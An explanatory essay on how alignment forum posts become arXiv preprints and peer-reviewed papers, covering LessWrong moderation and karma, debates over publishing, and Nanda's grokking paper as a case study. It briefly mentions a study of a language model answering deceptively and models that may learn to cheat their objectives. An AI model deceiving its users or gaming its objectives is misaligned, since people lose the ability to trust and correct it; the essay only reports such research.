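# How alignment forum posts become preprints, workshop papers and conference papers

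## What are forum posts, preprints, workshop papers and conference papers?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, act in line with human values and intentions. Researchers publish much of this work on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where they can post a piece the day they finish it and readers can reply in the comments. Some authors later rewrite their forum posts as academic papers and upload them to arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, or submit them to a workshop, conference or journal. These forms differ in who checks the work, how long the checking takes and how much employers and funders value the result.

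### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community forum about how to reason better. The site has covered AI from the start, and AI now takes up much of it. Anyone can open an account, but according to LessWrong's guide for new users, moderators read every newcomer's first post and first comment before it goes live. They look for a clear introduction, sound reasoning and some awareness of what others on the site have already argued. They hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard because so many want to write about it. Rejected pieces go on a public page, without the author's username, so that readers can question the moderators' decisions. In a notice to first-time posters, LessWrong's team describes the site as "somewhere in between a forum and a university or academic journal" and compares a first post to a university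 application.

After that first approval, the moderators watch a user's next few submissions and then mostly stop checking. The main exception is text written by language models. In early 2026 LessWrong began requiring authors to put any passage a model wrote or heavily revised into a labelled block. Software now rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector, whether the author is new or established. Authors may still use a model for light editing, research or code. The moderators reason that readers treat a post as testimony, so an author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim can't reasonably answer that they didn't write the sentence.

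The same team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018, for technical alignment research only. The two sites share a database, and everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong. Only members can post to the Forum directly. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of a 2021 page of answers on the Forum, put the membership at 50 to 100 people. To become a member, a person needs several existing members to be excited about their work; working on alignment professionally is not enough.

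Non-members can get a post onto the AI Alignment Forum in two ways. They can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the piece, or they can submit it to the Forum directly. The Forum promises a decision on direct submissions within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it refuses. The post is live on LessWrong during the review and stays there whatever the outcome. An outsider who gets past LessWrong's moderators therefore already reaches many of the Forum's readers, and acceptance by the Forum mostly adds a mark of approval.

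That mark used to be harder to get. In the discussion around *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, an interpretability researcher partway through a PhD recalled applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. A co-author who was already a member eventually reached a moderator, who suggested posting to LessWrong so that the post could be promoted to the Forum. The two decided to post from the co-author's account instead. The team opened direct submission to non-members in August 2021.

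### Votes and comments as review

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is the item's karma. A user's karma is the total for everything they have written, and it determines how much their votes count. According to LessWrong's *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a user with no karma and two from a user with 1,000. Users can also hold down the vote button to cast a strong vote, which counts for more. The front page weighs a post's karma against its age, so well-liked posts stay visible longer.

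An upvote means "I want to see more of this". Comments have a separate vote for agreement, so readers can upvote a well-argued comment even if they disagree with its conclusion, but posts don't have this second vote. A high score on a post therefore shows that readers wanted to see more like it, not that anyone checked the proof or reran the experiment. The score may also come from a fairly small number of readers whose votes count for more.

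The AI Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that an online forum seemed to offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". It is hard to dispute that a forum is faster, but how comprehensive its reviews are depends on who comments. A commenter on *Review AI alignment posts*, a proposal to organise reviews of forum work, doubted that such reviews would be good at details. The commenter thought that comments on existing posts seldom were, and that the typical forum commenter did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed Forum posts themselves to find out what peer review for alignment might look like.

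The other weakness of forum posts is that they get uneven attention. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue for the field, acknowledge that online distribution is very quick and that a few pieces get deep scrutiny, but they say that all except the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. They have a reason to stress the faults of existing venues, since they are promoting a competing one. Still, this fault is built into the design of forums, because no editor is responsible for finding readers for neglected posts.

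There is also some reason to question how LessWrong weights votes. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (2025) found no correlation between how well people write and how well they review, measured by how closely the scores they gave matched the community's consensus. The best reviewers were authors whose own papers scored in the middle of the range. LessWrong gives the most weight to users whose own writing has collected the most votes, which would be a mistake if the same pattern held there. It may not, because karma also comes from comments, which are often a kind of reviewing, and because agreeing with the consensus is only a rough measure of being right.

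### Preprints and papers

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review or without seeking it. Alignment preprints are nearly always posted on arXiv. Its moderators check that a submission is a suitable type of work for the archive, and a first-time author may need an established one to vouch for them, but arXiv does not peer-review the argument.

A workshop paper is a paper accepted by a one-day event attached to a conference. The organisers of ICML, one of the three large general machine learning conferences alongside NeurIPS and ICLR, describe their workshops as an informal forum for emerging questions. They want workshops to focus more on new ideas and open problems than the main conference does, and to leave plenty of time for discussion and posters. Researchers propose a workshop on a theme, and if it is accepted, they run it and select its papers. Review takes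 weeks and is lighter than at the main conference.

A main conference paper is part of the conference's central programme. Authors submit by the same deadline, and the organisers assign the submissions to reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers. The reviewers write reports, the authors respond, and more senior researchers decide which papers to accept. Machine learning is unusual in that conferences are the main place to publish. A main conference paper carries as much weight as a good journal article does in other fields, whereas in most sciences a conference paper is a minor item on a CV.

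A journal editor looks for reviewers suited to each article and can ask for several rounds of revision. There is usually no deadline. The journal alignment researchers consider most often is *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), whose editors put technical correctness ahead of how important a result seems.

| Form | Who checks it | Usual time | Formal publication? | Can others cite it? |
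|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Moderators for a newcomer's first post, then any reader | Minutes to days | No | Yes, by web address, but searches of academic indexes tend to miss it |
| Preprint | arXiv moderators, for suitability only | Days, sometimes weeks | No | Yes, and researchers do so routinely |
| Workshop paper | A few reviewers whom the organisers recruit | Weeks | Usually not | Yes |
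| Main conference paper | Several reviewers and a senior researcher | Months | Yes | Yes |
| Journal article | An editor and the reviewers the editor finds | Months, at some journals over a year | Yes | Yes |

In a Forum comment about reviewing, Farquhar gave two reasons why alignment researchers avoid peer-reviewed venues. Reviews are slow, with four months counting as a good turnaround, and few of the reviewers are experts in alignment. Farquhar still wanted more reviewing in the field, because it catches errors, pushes people to write more clearly and makes it easier for groups to use each other's work.

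### How formal review works

Most large machine learning venues use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers are not told each other's names. This is meant to keep an author's reputation from influencing reviewers, which ought to help unknown authors. A forum post undermines this anonymity because a reviewer who has read the post will recognise the paper. Venues mostly tolerate the problem and ask only that authors leave their names out of the submitted file and that reviewers not try to identify them.

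The Alignment Journal's founders see drawbacks in both confidential and public review. Confidential review lets people be frank and protects junior reviewers from reprisals, but it also lets lazy reviewers escape consequences and hides the dispute from readers. Fully public review, which is roughly what a comment thread is, makes participants more defensive and leaves a meandering record that is little use to later readers. As a compromise, the founders tentatively plan to keep reviewers anonymous during the process, name them by default once the journal accepts the paper, and publish a short assessment by one of them alongside it.

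Many machine learning venues handle submissions and peer review on a website called OpenReview. Authors upload papers there, reviewers post their reports, and authors and reviewers debate the papers. How much the public can see depends on the venue. TMLR hosts its reviewing on the site for openness. Where a venue publishes its reports, anyone can read what the reviewers objected to and how the authors replied. For a forum author who has never submitted a paper, these pages are probably the best available guide to what reviewers complain about.

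To save reviewers' time, editors or organisers may reject a paper on a first look, without sending it to review. This is called a desk rejection, and it typically happens because the paper is off topic, breaks the format rules, leaves the authors' names in or is plainly too weak. In the discussion under the Alignment Journal's first announcement, one participant worried about a flood of machine-written submissions. Another pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that waives its fees for almost anyone who asks, yet desk rejection by its editors appeared to be enough to keep junk away from reviewers.

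### How one project passes through several venues

A venue is archival if a paper that appears there counts as formally published. Authors cannot then publish the same work at another archival venue. Main conferences and journals are archival, while forums, arXiv and most workshops are not. A few workshops do publish formal proceedings, so authors need to check before submitting. Most archival venues also forbid authors from having the same paper under review at another archival venue at the same time.

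The usual sequence follows from this. Suppose someone posts an experiment on LessWrong in January. Commenters point out a missing control, the author runs it, and by April there is a preprint on arXiv. A workshop accepts a short version for the summer, and a few people at the poster suggest another comparison. In the autumn the author sends the full paper to a conference or to TMLR. The post, preprint and workshop paper did not prevent this later publication, and each gave the author a chance to fix something. Once the full paper is published, though, it can't be published again at another such venue. TMLR, for example, refuses any submission that overlaps with previously published work.

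In conversion, the post comes first, and it or the research behind it is then rewritten as a preprint or paper. Many projects run in another order. Often a team finishes the paper, puts it on arXiv and only then writes a post to announce it, with a summary for forum readers and perhaps some speculation that reviewers would have cut. LessWrong has a format for this, the link post, which points to a text hosted elsewhere. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, used it on 22 October 2026 to tell LessWrong readers that their journal had opened for submissions; the original is on the journal's blog. Other projects start from a workshop deadline, and the post and the preprint come out together after the acceptance. Readers therefore have to check the dates before concluding that a paper was converted from a post on the same work.

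### Independent researchers

Independent researchers do alignment research without a position at a university or an AI laboratory. Most live on grants or on a fellowship, for instance in a mentored programme like MATS. Funders sometimes use "independent" more loosely. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The announcement uses "independent" for work outside the frontier labs, which would include work by university professors.

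The choice of venue matters more for independent researchers than for professors. A stranger can take a university job as a sign that somebody has already vetted the person who holds it. An independent researcher needs other evidence for every grant renewal, job application or PhD application. Forum karma can serve as evidence to people who read the forum, but a computer science admissions committee has probably never heard of it and would have to read and judge the posts itself. If a paper has been accepted, the committee can rely on the reviewers' judgement.

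By that standard, workshops fall awkwardly in the middle. The Alignment Journal's founders rightly criticize them for filtering poorly, costing a lot to attend and not providing a formal publication that counts toward a career. But acceptance can matter more to someone whose only record so far is a LessWrong profile than to an established academic, because it may be the first time that reviewers with no connection to the forum have read and approved their work.

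## Should forum authors write papers at all?

In August 2022 Jan Brauner, an alignment researcher, argued on LessWrong that many forum posts belonged on arXiv too. David Krueger, then an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, wrote in a March 2023 post called *Publish or Perish* that he wanted alignment researchers outside academia to submit their work to machine learning venues. He also suggested that funders make their money conditional on "legible" outputs, meaning work that outsiders can follow and judge.

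Commenters on both posts argued about three decisions at once: whether to write more clearly, whether to post a preprint and whether to seek peer review. An author can write clearly without leaving the forum, or post a preprint without submitting it for peer review. Much of the disagreement disappears when we consider the decisions separately, and what remains is mainly about peer review. Nobody defended bad writing, and even Krueger's most thorough critic thought a preprint was sometimes a great choice.

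### What a preprint adds to a forum post

Brauner mainly argued that a preprint gets more readers. Papers on arXiv show up in Google Scholar, and newsletters and filtering tools pick them up. They also collect citations that people can see when searching, which brings more readers and then more citations. He listed two smaller benefits, that a preprint secures the author's credit for an idea and is easier for other researchers to cite. He wanted arXiv used only for research contributions with an audience beyond LessWrong, which he thought ruled out most posts there. One of his examples was Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI, which reached arXiv more than a year after it first came out.

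The claim about search holds up best. A commenter who used to prepare evidence summaries for governments and companies said that anything missing from Google Scholar and the publication databases almost never made it into a summary. Hans Waschke-Wischedag (2023) similarly complained in *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion* that most researchers will never notice work published only on forums or an author's own website. A sceptic under Brauner's post replied that a search for an AI safety topic already puts LessWrong and the Alignment Forum at the top, and that a web page is nicer to read than a PDF. The point about search is probably right for people who already know the field's vocabulary and use an ordinary search engine, but it doesn't help people who search Google Scholar and publication databases, as the commenter did. So a preprint gains an author little among forum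 readers but possibly a lot among people outside the forums.

Citations are less certain, because they build on earlier citations and a new paper starts with none. David Manheim reported in comments on the Alignment Forum that one preprint that began as a forum post had more than 50 citations, while Google had not yet indexed any for two newer ones.

Brauner himself was unsure about credit. A forum post carries a name and a public date, which is good evidence of who had an idea first. But academics may not feel obliged to cite a post, so somebody could extend it slightly and get credit for all of it. A preprint gives the author a stronger claim under academic custom, even though it is no better evidence of who had the idea first. Another commenter liked preprints because they let an author show work to outsiders without also announcing membership of what the commenter called a "somewhat weird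 group".

A different objection was that some authors had deliberately kept their reports quiet to avoid speeding up AI development. Another participant thought such worries negligible. They don't apply to most posts, which are already public.

Posting an unclear forum article as a preprint, without rewriting it, doesn't make it easier to understand or judge. One commenter showed forum articles to people working in machine learning, and some said the articles had too little code or mathematics for them to tell whether the work was right or wrong. A mainstream machine learning researcher who had hated academic writing as a graduate student often found LessWrong research even harder to understand.

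### Does staying off the academic circuit protect authors from competition?

Krueger's post gave a stylised account of a few conversations with alignment researchers outside academia. He would urge them to write up their work for machine learning venues. They would answer that this took a lot of effort and that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. He would reply that they were not reaching strangers with useful expertise, at a time when machine learning researchers were starting to take AI risk seriously. They would concede this but say they didn't know how to write such papers and had no time or energy to learn.

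His first conclusion was the proposal about funding. His second, which he labelled cynical, was that not publishing is a good way to build a moat around one's research. People who want to work on the topic have to talk to the author, who becomes a gatekeeper, and someone more skilled is unlikely to demolish the work or do it better.

One reader was puzzled by this, since anyone can read Alignment Forum posts for free, which many journals don't allow. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, thought people's stated motives were their real ones, and that they had judged academic formatting not worth the effort. If they were fooling themselves, he said, boredom and frustration with the publication process explained it much better than fear of rivals. He added that publishing only on LessWrong makes an author's ideas easier to steal, so it would protect poorly against rivals.

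Krueger narrowed the claim in his replies. He said that people's behaviour created a moat, without necessarily claiming that anyone wanted one, even subconsciously. More competition, he said, would give them a reason to write better, for academics or just for other people. He added that a lot of alignment work never became public, and what did appear was often a Google document of around 100 pages. He thought academics had good reasons to ignore material that fell short of their standards of rigour and presentation.

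This narrower version of the argument is strong for private documents, which outsiders can't read and so can't criticise, but weak for clear public posts, which anyone can criticise. A long public post full of local jargon falls in between, and its author could remove most of the barrier to outside criticism by rewriting it, without posting it to arXiv or submitting it to a conference. Peer review adds a guarantee that a few people will look for faults.

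### What does a conference paper cost?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made the fullest case against conference papers. He compared three uses of a researcher's time: figuring things out, explaining the results to people already worried about AI catastrophe, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. He endorsed doing some of each, but judged, without giving data, that for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would cut the first two by half or more, and by much more if it affected which problem they chose to work on.

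Byrnes also doubted that papers reach academics especially well. Someone who can write a machine learning paper can write a blog post free of alignment jargon in far less time, and he thought the post would have a comparable chance of being widely read. Many conference papers go nearly unread too. If the academic style and ease of citation matter, a preprint provides both without the wait for reviewers. He compared alignment to climate modelling, where he would want the modellers to spend most of their time talking to each other in their own terms while other people write the popular books.

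His own career was his best evidence. After two years of full-time alignment work, he had written no peer-reviewed papers on it and had no immediate plans to write any. He wrote posts for neuroscientists that assumed no forum background, emailed researchers whose work he discussed, and sometimes asked them for feedback before posting. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same hours on papers. Now and then researchers told him he might be the first person to read their paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and referees.

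Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and that the median member of the community would be better off if they engaged with outsiders as he did. But he thought this was in many ways harder than publishing, and that early-career researchers struggle to get taken seriously without a record that outsiders can check. Byrnes had a PhD, and many of the others did not. Manheim seems right. Byrnes shows that an author can reach academics without papers, but a newcomer who skips the paper may not send the emails or get answers to them. Byrnes also said that he had nothing that would fit a machine learning conference, unlike an author with a finished experiment on a language model.

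Manheim also worried that people who have never written a reviewed paper can't properly weigh the drawbacks of writing one and never learn the skills. He urged everyone to write at least one. He said he might be underestimating how hard the first one is, but he thought peers could provide plenty of help.

Producing a manuscript has become much easier since then. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) describes how a coding agent, given a few starting papers, a generic outline of the research process and a few hours on a GPU machine, could produce a plausible workshop submission, including experiments. Turning a finished forum post into a paper should be easier still. This weakens Byrnes's argument about the hours spent writing and formatting, but it has much less effect on the argument about choosing problems to suit reviewers. An author also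 still has to check every claim and wait months for a decision.

### Who gets the benefit of publication?

Manheim thought that authors who found papers not worth the trouble were miscalculating. He called publication a public good, meaning that most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a paper takes four weeks to write, brings the author benefits worth one week of work, and saves other researchers six weeks between them. An author who considers only their own time and benefits won't write it, and the field ends up three weeks worse off.

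But the research the author would otherwise have done is also a public good. If those four weeks could have produced a result worth ten weeks to everybody else, the field does better without the paper. This was Byrnes's point, and calling publication a public good doesn't answer it. Kokotajlo told Manheim that people were mostly asking whether papers were worth it to the world, though some were perhaps more self-focused. If he was right, most of them weren't making the mistake Manheim described.

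Forum authors might still have misjudged whether papers were worth writing, because they notice the hours they spend on formatting but never hear from readers who failed to find the post. Manheim asked how much of the value of good work is lost when its author writes it up informally or shares it with few people, and Kokotajlo agreed that it was probably a big chunk. I think this is the better form of the public-goods argument, because it applies even to authors who care only about the field.

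Byrnes thought private incentives pushed the other way, because grants, jobs and status come from visible signs of progress, which tempts everyone to neglect progress itself. Academics often complain about colleagues who oversell results, chase fashionable topics or split one finding into several papers. He and Manheim may each be right about different people. A university researcher whose promotion depends on papers will probably write too many, while someone whose grants come from LessWrong readers has little to gain from writing any. Byrnes recognised the second case, but leaned towards thinking the community already spent slightly too much effort on reaching machine learning researchers.

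Krueger's funding condition would have been something like the way governments often pay for public goods. One commenter objected that thousands of academics already had to produce legible outputs to keep their funding, and asked what another dozen would change. Krueger answered that nobody was funding those academics to produce the right kinds of outputs. That is a fair answer, but it means funders still have to judge which work is worth having, and they can't do that by counting papers. In a separate forum discussion of academic incentives, another commenter argued that funders shouldn't reward publishing at all unless they can reward it only when it does some good. Raffel's experiment strengthens this objection, since an agent can now produce a legible output in an afternoon.

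Several people in the threads suggested paying somebody to turn the best posts into papers. Brauner told busy researchers to outsource the work, and others thought one specialist could do it more efficiently than authors who each had to learn how. This would meet Manheim's concern without taking much time from the research Byrnes wanted to protect.

### Might the work already exist?

Manheim also warned that it is very easy to tell yourself your work is real progress when reviewers might quickly demolish it for repeating literature you have never seen, or because you haven't thought it through. Another participant cited "semiotic physics", a series of forum discussions that applied the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models, and complained that people talked as though nobody had tried this before. The participant named no earlier work, however, and admitted to being unable to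 follow the mathematics.

Manheim gave a better example from his own work. He had put a paper on "dynamic safety envelopes" on arXiv without realising that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, and others had already superseded it. He later thought he should not have posted it. Posting it didn't expose the problem, because arXiv's moderators don't check whether an idea is new. A conference reviewer who didn't follow alignment research might have missed it too. Reviewers are most useful when the overlooked work is in mainstream machine learning, which they know.

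Much of the protection against duplication comes earlier, when someone writing a paper searches for related work to cite. A forum author can do the same search before posting. The risk of duplication is therefore a good reason to read more widely and ask experts, but only a moderate reason to submit to a conference.

A commenter raised a broader worry about rigour, quoting the economist Robin Hanson's view that amateurs tend to lose their early lead because they rely on informal conversation and on agreement within a small circle. Another replied that Hanson's own influence came mostly from some 3,000 blog posts and hardly at all from about 100 academic publications. The first commenter answered that Hanson had done both and used the blog to develop more disciplined ideas, and asked what happens to rigour when somebody only blogs. Hanson's career can't settle that question, but it shows that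 an author can do both.

### Are public comments better than journal review?

Some forum users disagreed with Krueger and thought other fields should copy the Alignment Forum instead. A commenter who had just moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". The commenter argued that everyone sees far more analysis in the same time when blog readers argue in the open than when experts discuss a journal article in private. The commenter thought rigour was a separate issue, which a site could handle with tags that distinguish long, careful work from quick notes.

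Byrnes later posted a peer review as an Alignment Forum comment. He had spent a day writing it as an anonymous reviewer, then decided to publish it under his own name. The paper was about a way of training language models to be less deceptive. In one test, a model answered one question honestly and another deceptively. After the researchers trained it to have the same internal activations for both questions, it answered both honestly. Byrnes thought this result was unsurprising, and he also criticised the paper's analogy with neuroscience.

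The researchers set the neuroscience aside and defended their result, saying it wasn't obvious why the honest answer should win, since their training treated the two questions symmetrically. They also told Byrnes that he had misunderstood what they trained on. He apologised and put a warning on his original comment, but stood by his main criticism. One of the researchers then admitted misunderstanding him as well, and they discussed whether the method would work beyond toy examples. Another reader objected that a "famous dictum" in the review lacked experimental support, and Byrnes conceded that he should have phrased it more carefully.

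In a confidential review, outside readers would have seen neither the criticism nor the corrections to it. But the comment existed only because a formal review process had asked Byrnes to spend a day on the paper. Open discussion improved the review once it was written, but most posts have no organiser to find a reviewer like Byrnes.

Speed also matters less to a reader who can't judge the work. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site about how to do the most good, argued that decision-makers lack the time and expertise to evaluate every technical claim, and that governments rely on peer review for this reason. But acceptance is an imperfect guide, because flawed papers get through conference review. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) argues that reforming review is unlikely to solve this problem, because reviewers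 have too little incentive to do better. It proposes an official place at conferences for criticism of published work, which would be something like a forum's comment section but with more prestige.

Manheim's practical advice fits this fairly well. He unambiguously endorsed starting with a preprint, which has many of the benefits of publication without the burden of review, but brings less feedback. An author who wants more feedback can also submit the paper to a journal and decide after reading the reviews whether to continue. This works well for the author, but less well for unpaid reviewers whose reports go unused.

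### Where the participants went from there

Kokotajlo agreed with Krueger that more LessWrong authors should make their work publishable. In the argument about motives, he had only been explaining what other people believed. He wrote that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and that now they were "out of time so the time is right".

About two years after *Publish or Perish*, Manheim wrote that its claim was still important and neglected, but that the community had moved significantly in its direction. He has also said that many people in AI safety wrongly ignored the benefits of academic credentials. He thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky had good reasons to avoid academia, but that others followed him without asking whether those reasons applied to them. Manheim has kept posting on LessWrong, where his page lists six posts between 9 July and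 14 October 2025, one of which links to a paper on arXiv.

Byrnes hired someone to turn his 2022 series on brain-like AI into a PDF preprint. arXiv rejected it, so he put it on OSF, another research archive. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, he reports that he has since updated the whole series on the forum, with a list of changes at the bottom of each post. Krueger has turned towards a wider public. By November 2025 he was hiring for a new nonprofit, Evitable, and linking on LessWrong to essays in his Substack newsletter, including one arguing that AI is not inevitable.

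## What has to change for a post to become a paper?

Like Byrnes, Neel Nanda had a PDF rejected by arXiv. In August 2022, the forum post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) explained how a small neural network could memorise its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learn the general rule behind them, which researchers call grokking. Nanda, who led the project, had left the AI company Anthropic and was working independently. He printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, whose moderators rejected it as a "Blog post", a type of content they don't accept.

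Other forum users blamed the formatting. One reported that Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently liked the content, and another noted that the post already had an introduction and a bulleted list of claims, as a paper would. Nanda paid someone about $200 to typeset the post in LaTeX, the system most machine learning researchers use to write papers. arXiv rejected that version too, this time without giving a reason. He gave up for a while and took the episode as evidence that putting posts on arXiv isn't easy.

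He eventually succeeded with a full rewrite. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presented the same discovery with a different main claim, many more experiments and three more authors. It reached arXiv in January 2023, and ICLR listed it among its top 25% papers that year. A LaTeX layout alone clearly hadn't satisfied arXiv's moderators, but so much else changed in the rewrite that nobody can say which change did.

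### What the network learned

The task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 comes to 7. Nanda trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind chatbots, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, it had memorised those answers but still failed on the other sums. At around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

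Nanda worked out the network's method from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this kind of reverse engineering mechanistic interpretability. The network turns the inputs a and b into the angles wa and wb, where w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the sum of the angles. Then it scores each possible answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)).

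That score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but with a single wave, some wrong answers also score very close to 1. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five waves.

To find out when this method developed, Nanda deleted the five waves from the network's outputs at many points in training and measured how much worse it did on the sums it had memorised. At first the deletion made little difference. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes it hurt performance more and more, even though the network was still failing on unseen sums, so the general method was forming long before the test results improved. The sudden jump in test results came afterwards, when weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed what was left of the memorised answers.

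The result has held up well. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated such measures of hidden progress. Researchers later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising mechanism, and used this explanation to correctly predict two new effects.

| | Forum post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
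| Leading claim | Grokking is closely related to phase changes, which are sudden gains in an ability during training | Reverse engineering a network can reveal gradual progress behind a sudden change |
| Networks analysed | One in detail | One in detail, with checks on about 30 others |
| Controls | Mainly the amount of training data | Also random starting points, depth, other clock sizes and other ways of discouraging complexity |
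| Earlier research | Links in the text and footnotes | A related work section and a reference list |
| Authors | Two | Five |
| Length | A 43-minute read, plus a code notebook | About nine pages, plus more than 20 pages of appendices |

### Choosing what to claim

Nanda has since supervised more than 20 papers, and he wrote down his advice to their authors in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025). He recommends building a paper around one to three specific claims, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. To choose them, he suggests listing everything learned from the project, showing the list to somebody and asking which items interest them. The other items go in an appendix or are cut.

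In the grokking post, by contrast, Nanda went beyond reverse engineering the network. He argued that phase changes are everywhere in large models and offered three explanations of how a network's components come to work together. He also discussed possible implications for detecting deceptive AI, listed dozens of follow-up projects and advertised for a research assistant. He labelled his confidence in each major part with an "epistemic status", a forum convention that lets authors put firm results next to guesses without misleading readers.

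For the paper, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested making progress measures the central idea. The experiments on phase changes in other tasks and the intuitive explanation of grokking went into appendices. Nanda later regretted that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up there. Even after these cuts, he still thought the paper combined two papers, one about the network's method and one about how that method forms, and the authors had to fit both within one page limit.

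The motivation changed as well. Nanda admitted in the post that he did the project because he was on holiday and couldn't resist the puzzle, and that he came up with his arguments for its relevance to alignment afterwards. The paper opens with the risk that larger models may abruptly acquire new behaviours, including finding ways to cheat on their objectives. This gives a stranger a better reason to read on. But the paper's closing discussion leaves out the post's useful warning that grokking itself probably doesn't matter for large language models, since they rarely see the same training example twice.

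### Adding controls and ablations

The experiments improved the most, although the post already had some ablations, which remove or replace part of a system to see whether that part matters. The post and the paper both report the most striking number, that a weighted sum of the five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

The post lacked evidence that other networks would learn the same method. Nanda wrote in a footnote that he had looked at several, though not exhaustively, and his list of future projects included trying more random starting points and alternatives to weight decay. Jess Smith and Lawrence Chan did much of this for the paper. Four more networks with different random starting points all used the same method, though with three or four waves instead of five and at different frequencies. Deleting those waves raised the networks' loss, a measure of error,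 from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the roughly 4.7 that blind guessing gives. When the researchers instead deleted everything except those waves, the loss fell.

Some of the checks also revealed limits to the result. On a clock with 53 hours, networks learned the general rule only after the researchers made weight decay five times stronger. On one with 401 hours, the researchers never saw grokking, because networks learned the rule immediately if they had enough training data and never learned it if they had too little. In one of the networks that had more training data, the waves accounted for only 64% of the variation in its outputs, a poor fit to the explanation. Readers of the post would have known that grokking needs a limited amount of data, but not how sensitive it is to the exact setup.

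The paper explained a network and didn't propose a technique, so it had no rival method as a baseline. Its comparisons were with the intact network, blind guessing and networks trained without weight decay, which didn't grok. Nanda is strict about baselines for papers that do propose a technique. He thinks researchers put too much effort into their own method and too little into the baselines, so they show that their method works but not that anyone should use it. When a method has several new parts, he wants authors to remove them one at a time.

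He also tells authors to assume they have made a mistake and look for it, and to recheck at least three-quarters of the experiments they report. Because exploratory researchers test so many ideas, he would distrust any finding that chance alone would produce more than once in a thousand tries. One of his examples comes from a later project of his own. Before the main results came in, he predicted the method a network would use, and the results seemed to confirm it. Other researchers then showed that the network was doing something different.

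More experiments also leave more room for errors. In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues write that weaker weight decay makes grokking slower, but in the same sentence they give 3,000 passes for the weakest setting and 20,000 for the strongest. The graph's caption matches the claim, so the numbers are probably swapped. Nanda says hardly anyone reads appendices, so they are a convenient place to put checks, but reviewers can't be relied on to catch mistakes there.

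### Searching the literature

The post linked to a fair amount of earlier work but used it differently from the paper. In the post, Nanda mentioned research by Boaz Barak and colleagues on hidden progress in training only as a possible place to look for more phase changes. The paper takes its central concept from that research. It then explains that Barak and colleagues had started from a theoretical proof, while Nanda and his co-authors found their measures by examining a trained network. Reading related work more closely gave the paper its main claim as well as its references.

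In the post, Nanda called the network's method new, then added in a footnote that it was new to him and that a friend had thought of it independently. A forum reader will probably forgive this, but a reviewer may not. Nanda now advises authors to state very clearly in the introduction which parts are new and which are standard. The same paper can look arrogant or modest depending on how clearly it separates the two.

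But Nanda thinks reviewers put too much emphasis on novelty. Careful replications and failures of promising ideas add to what a field knows, but reviewers often don't treat them as novel. A forum post doesn't have to pass this test, so an author whose main result is that something didn't work may have good reason to stop at the post or a preprint. Nanda prefers to do the research he considers most valuable and then "shoe-horn" it into a form reviewers like. He admits that he is in a position to do this and that many researchers aren't.

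### Limits, vocabulary and format

Forum authors already tend to state limits well. In the grokking post, Nanda acknowledged that the network was a toy with far more capacity than it needed, and that the explanation relied on undefined ideas like "simplicity". The paper's discussion is shorter and more practical. The limits it gives are that the measures are specific to one task, took a lot of manual work to find, and can't predict when a network will suddenly improve.

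Both versions nevertheless include the claim to have "fully" reverse engineered the network, which reviewers evidently accepted. But about 15% of the network's middle-layer units didn't fit the proposed description well, and Nanda later said there were details the team never fully understood.

Explaining or replacing terms that outsiders don't know helps every reader, but adopting a more solemn tone helps hardly anyone. Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022) is a better example of the first kind of change than the grokking post. The paper concerns a controversial programme, championed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work out the theory of how a dependable AI agent should reason. Issa Rice's original post had a title that used the abbreviation HRAD without explaining it and mentioned finding the crux of a debate about "realism about rationality".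 Someone who hadn't followed that debate could hardly guess the subject. Rice announced the paper as a revised and expanded version of the post. Its title spells out the abbreviation, and its first sentence cites books and papers on AI safety that a newcomer can look up.

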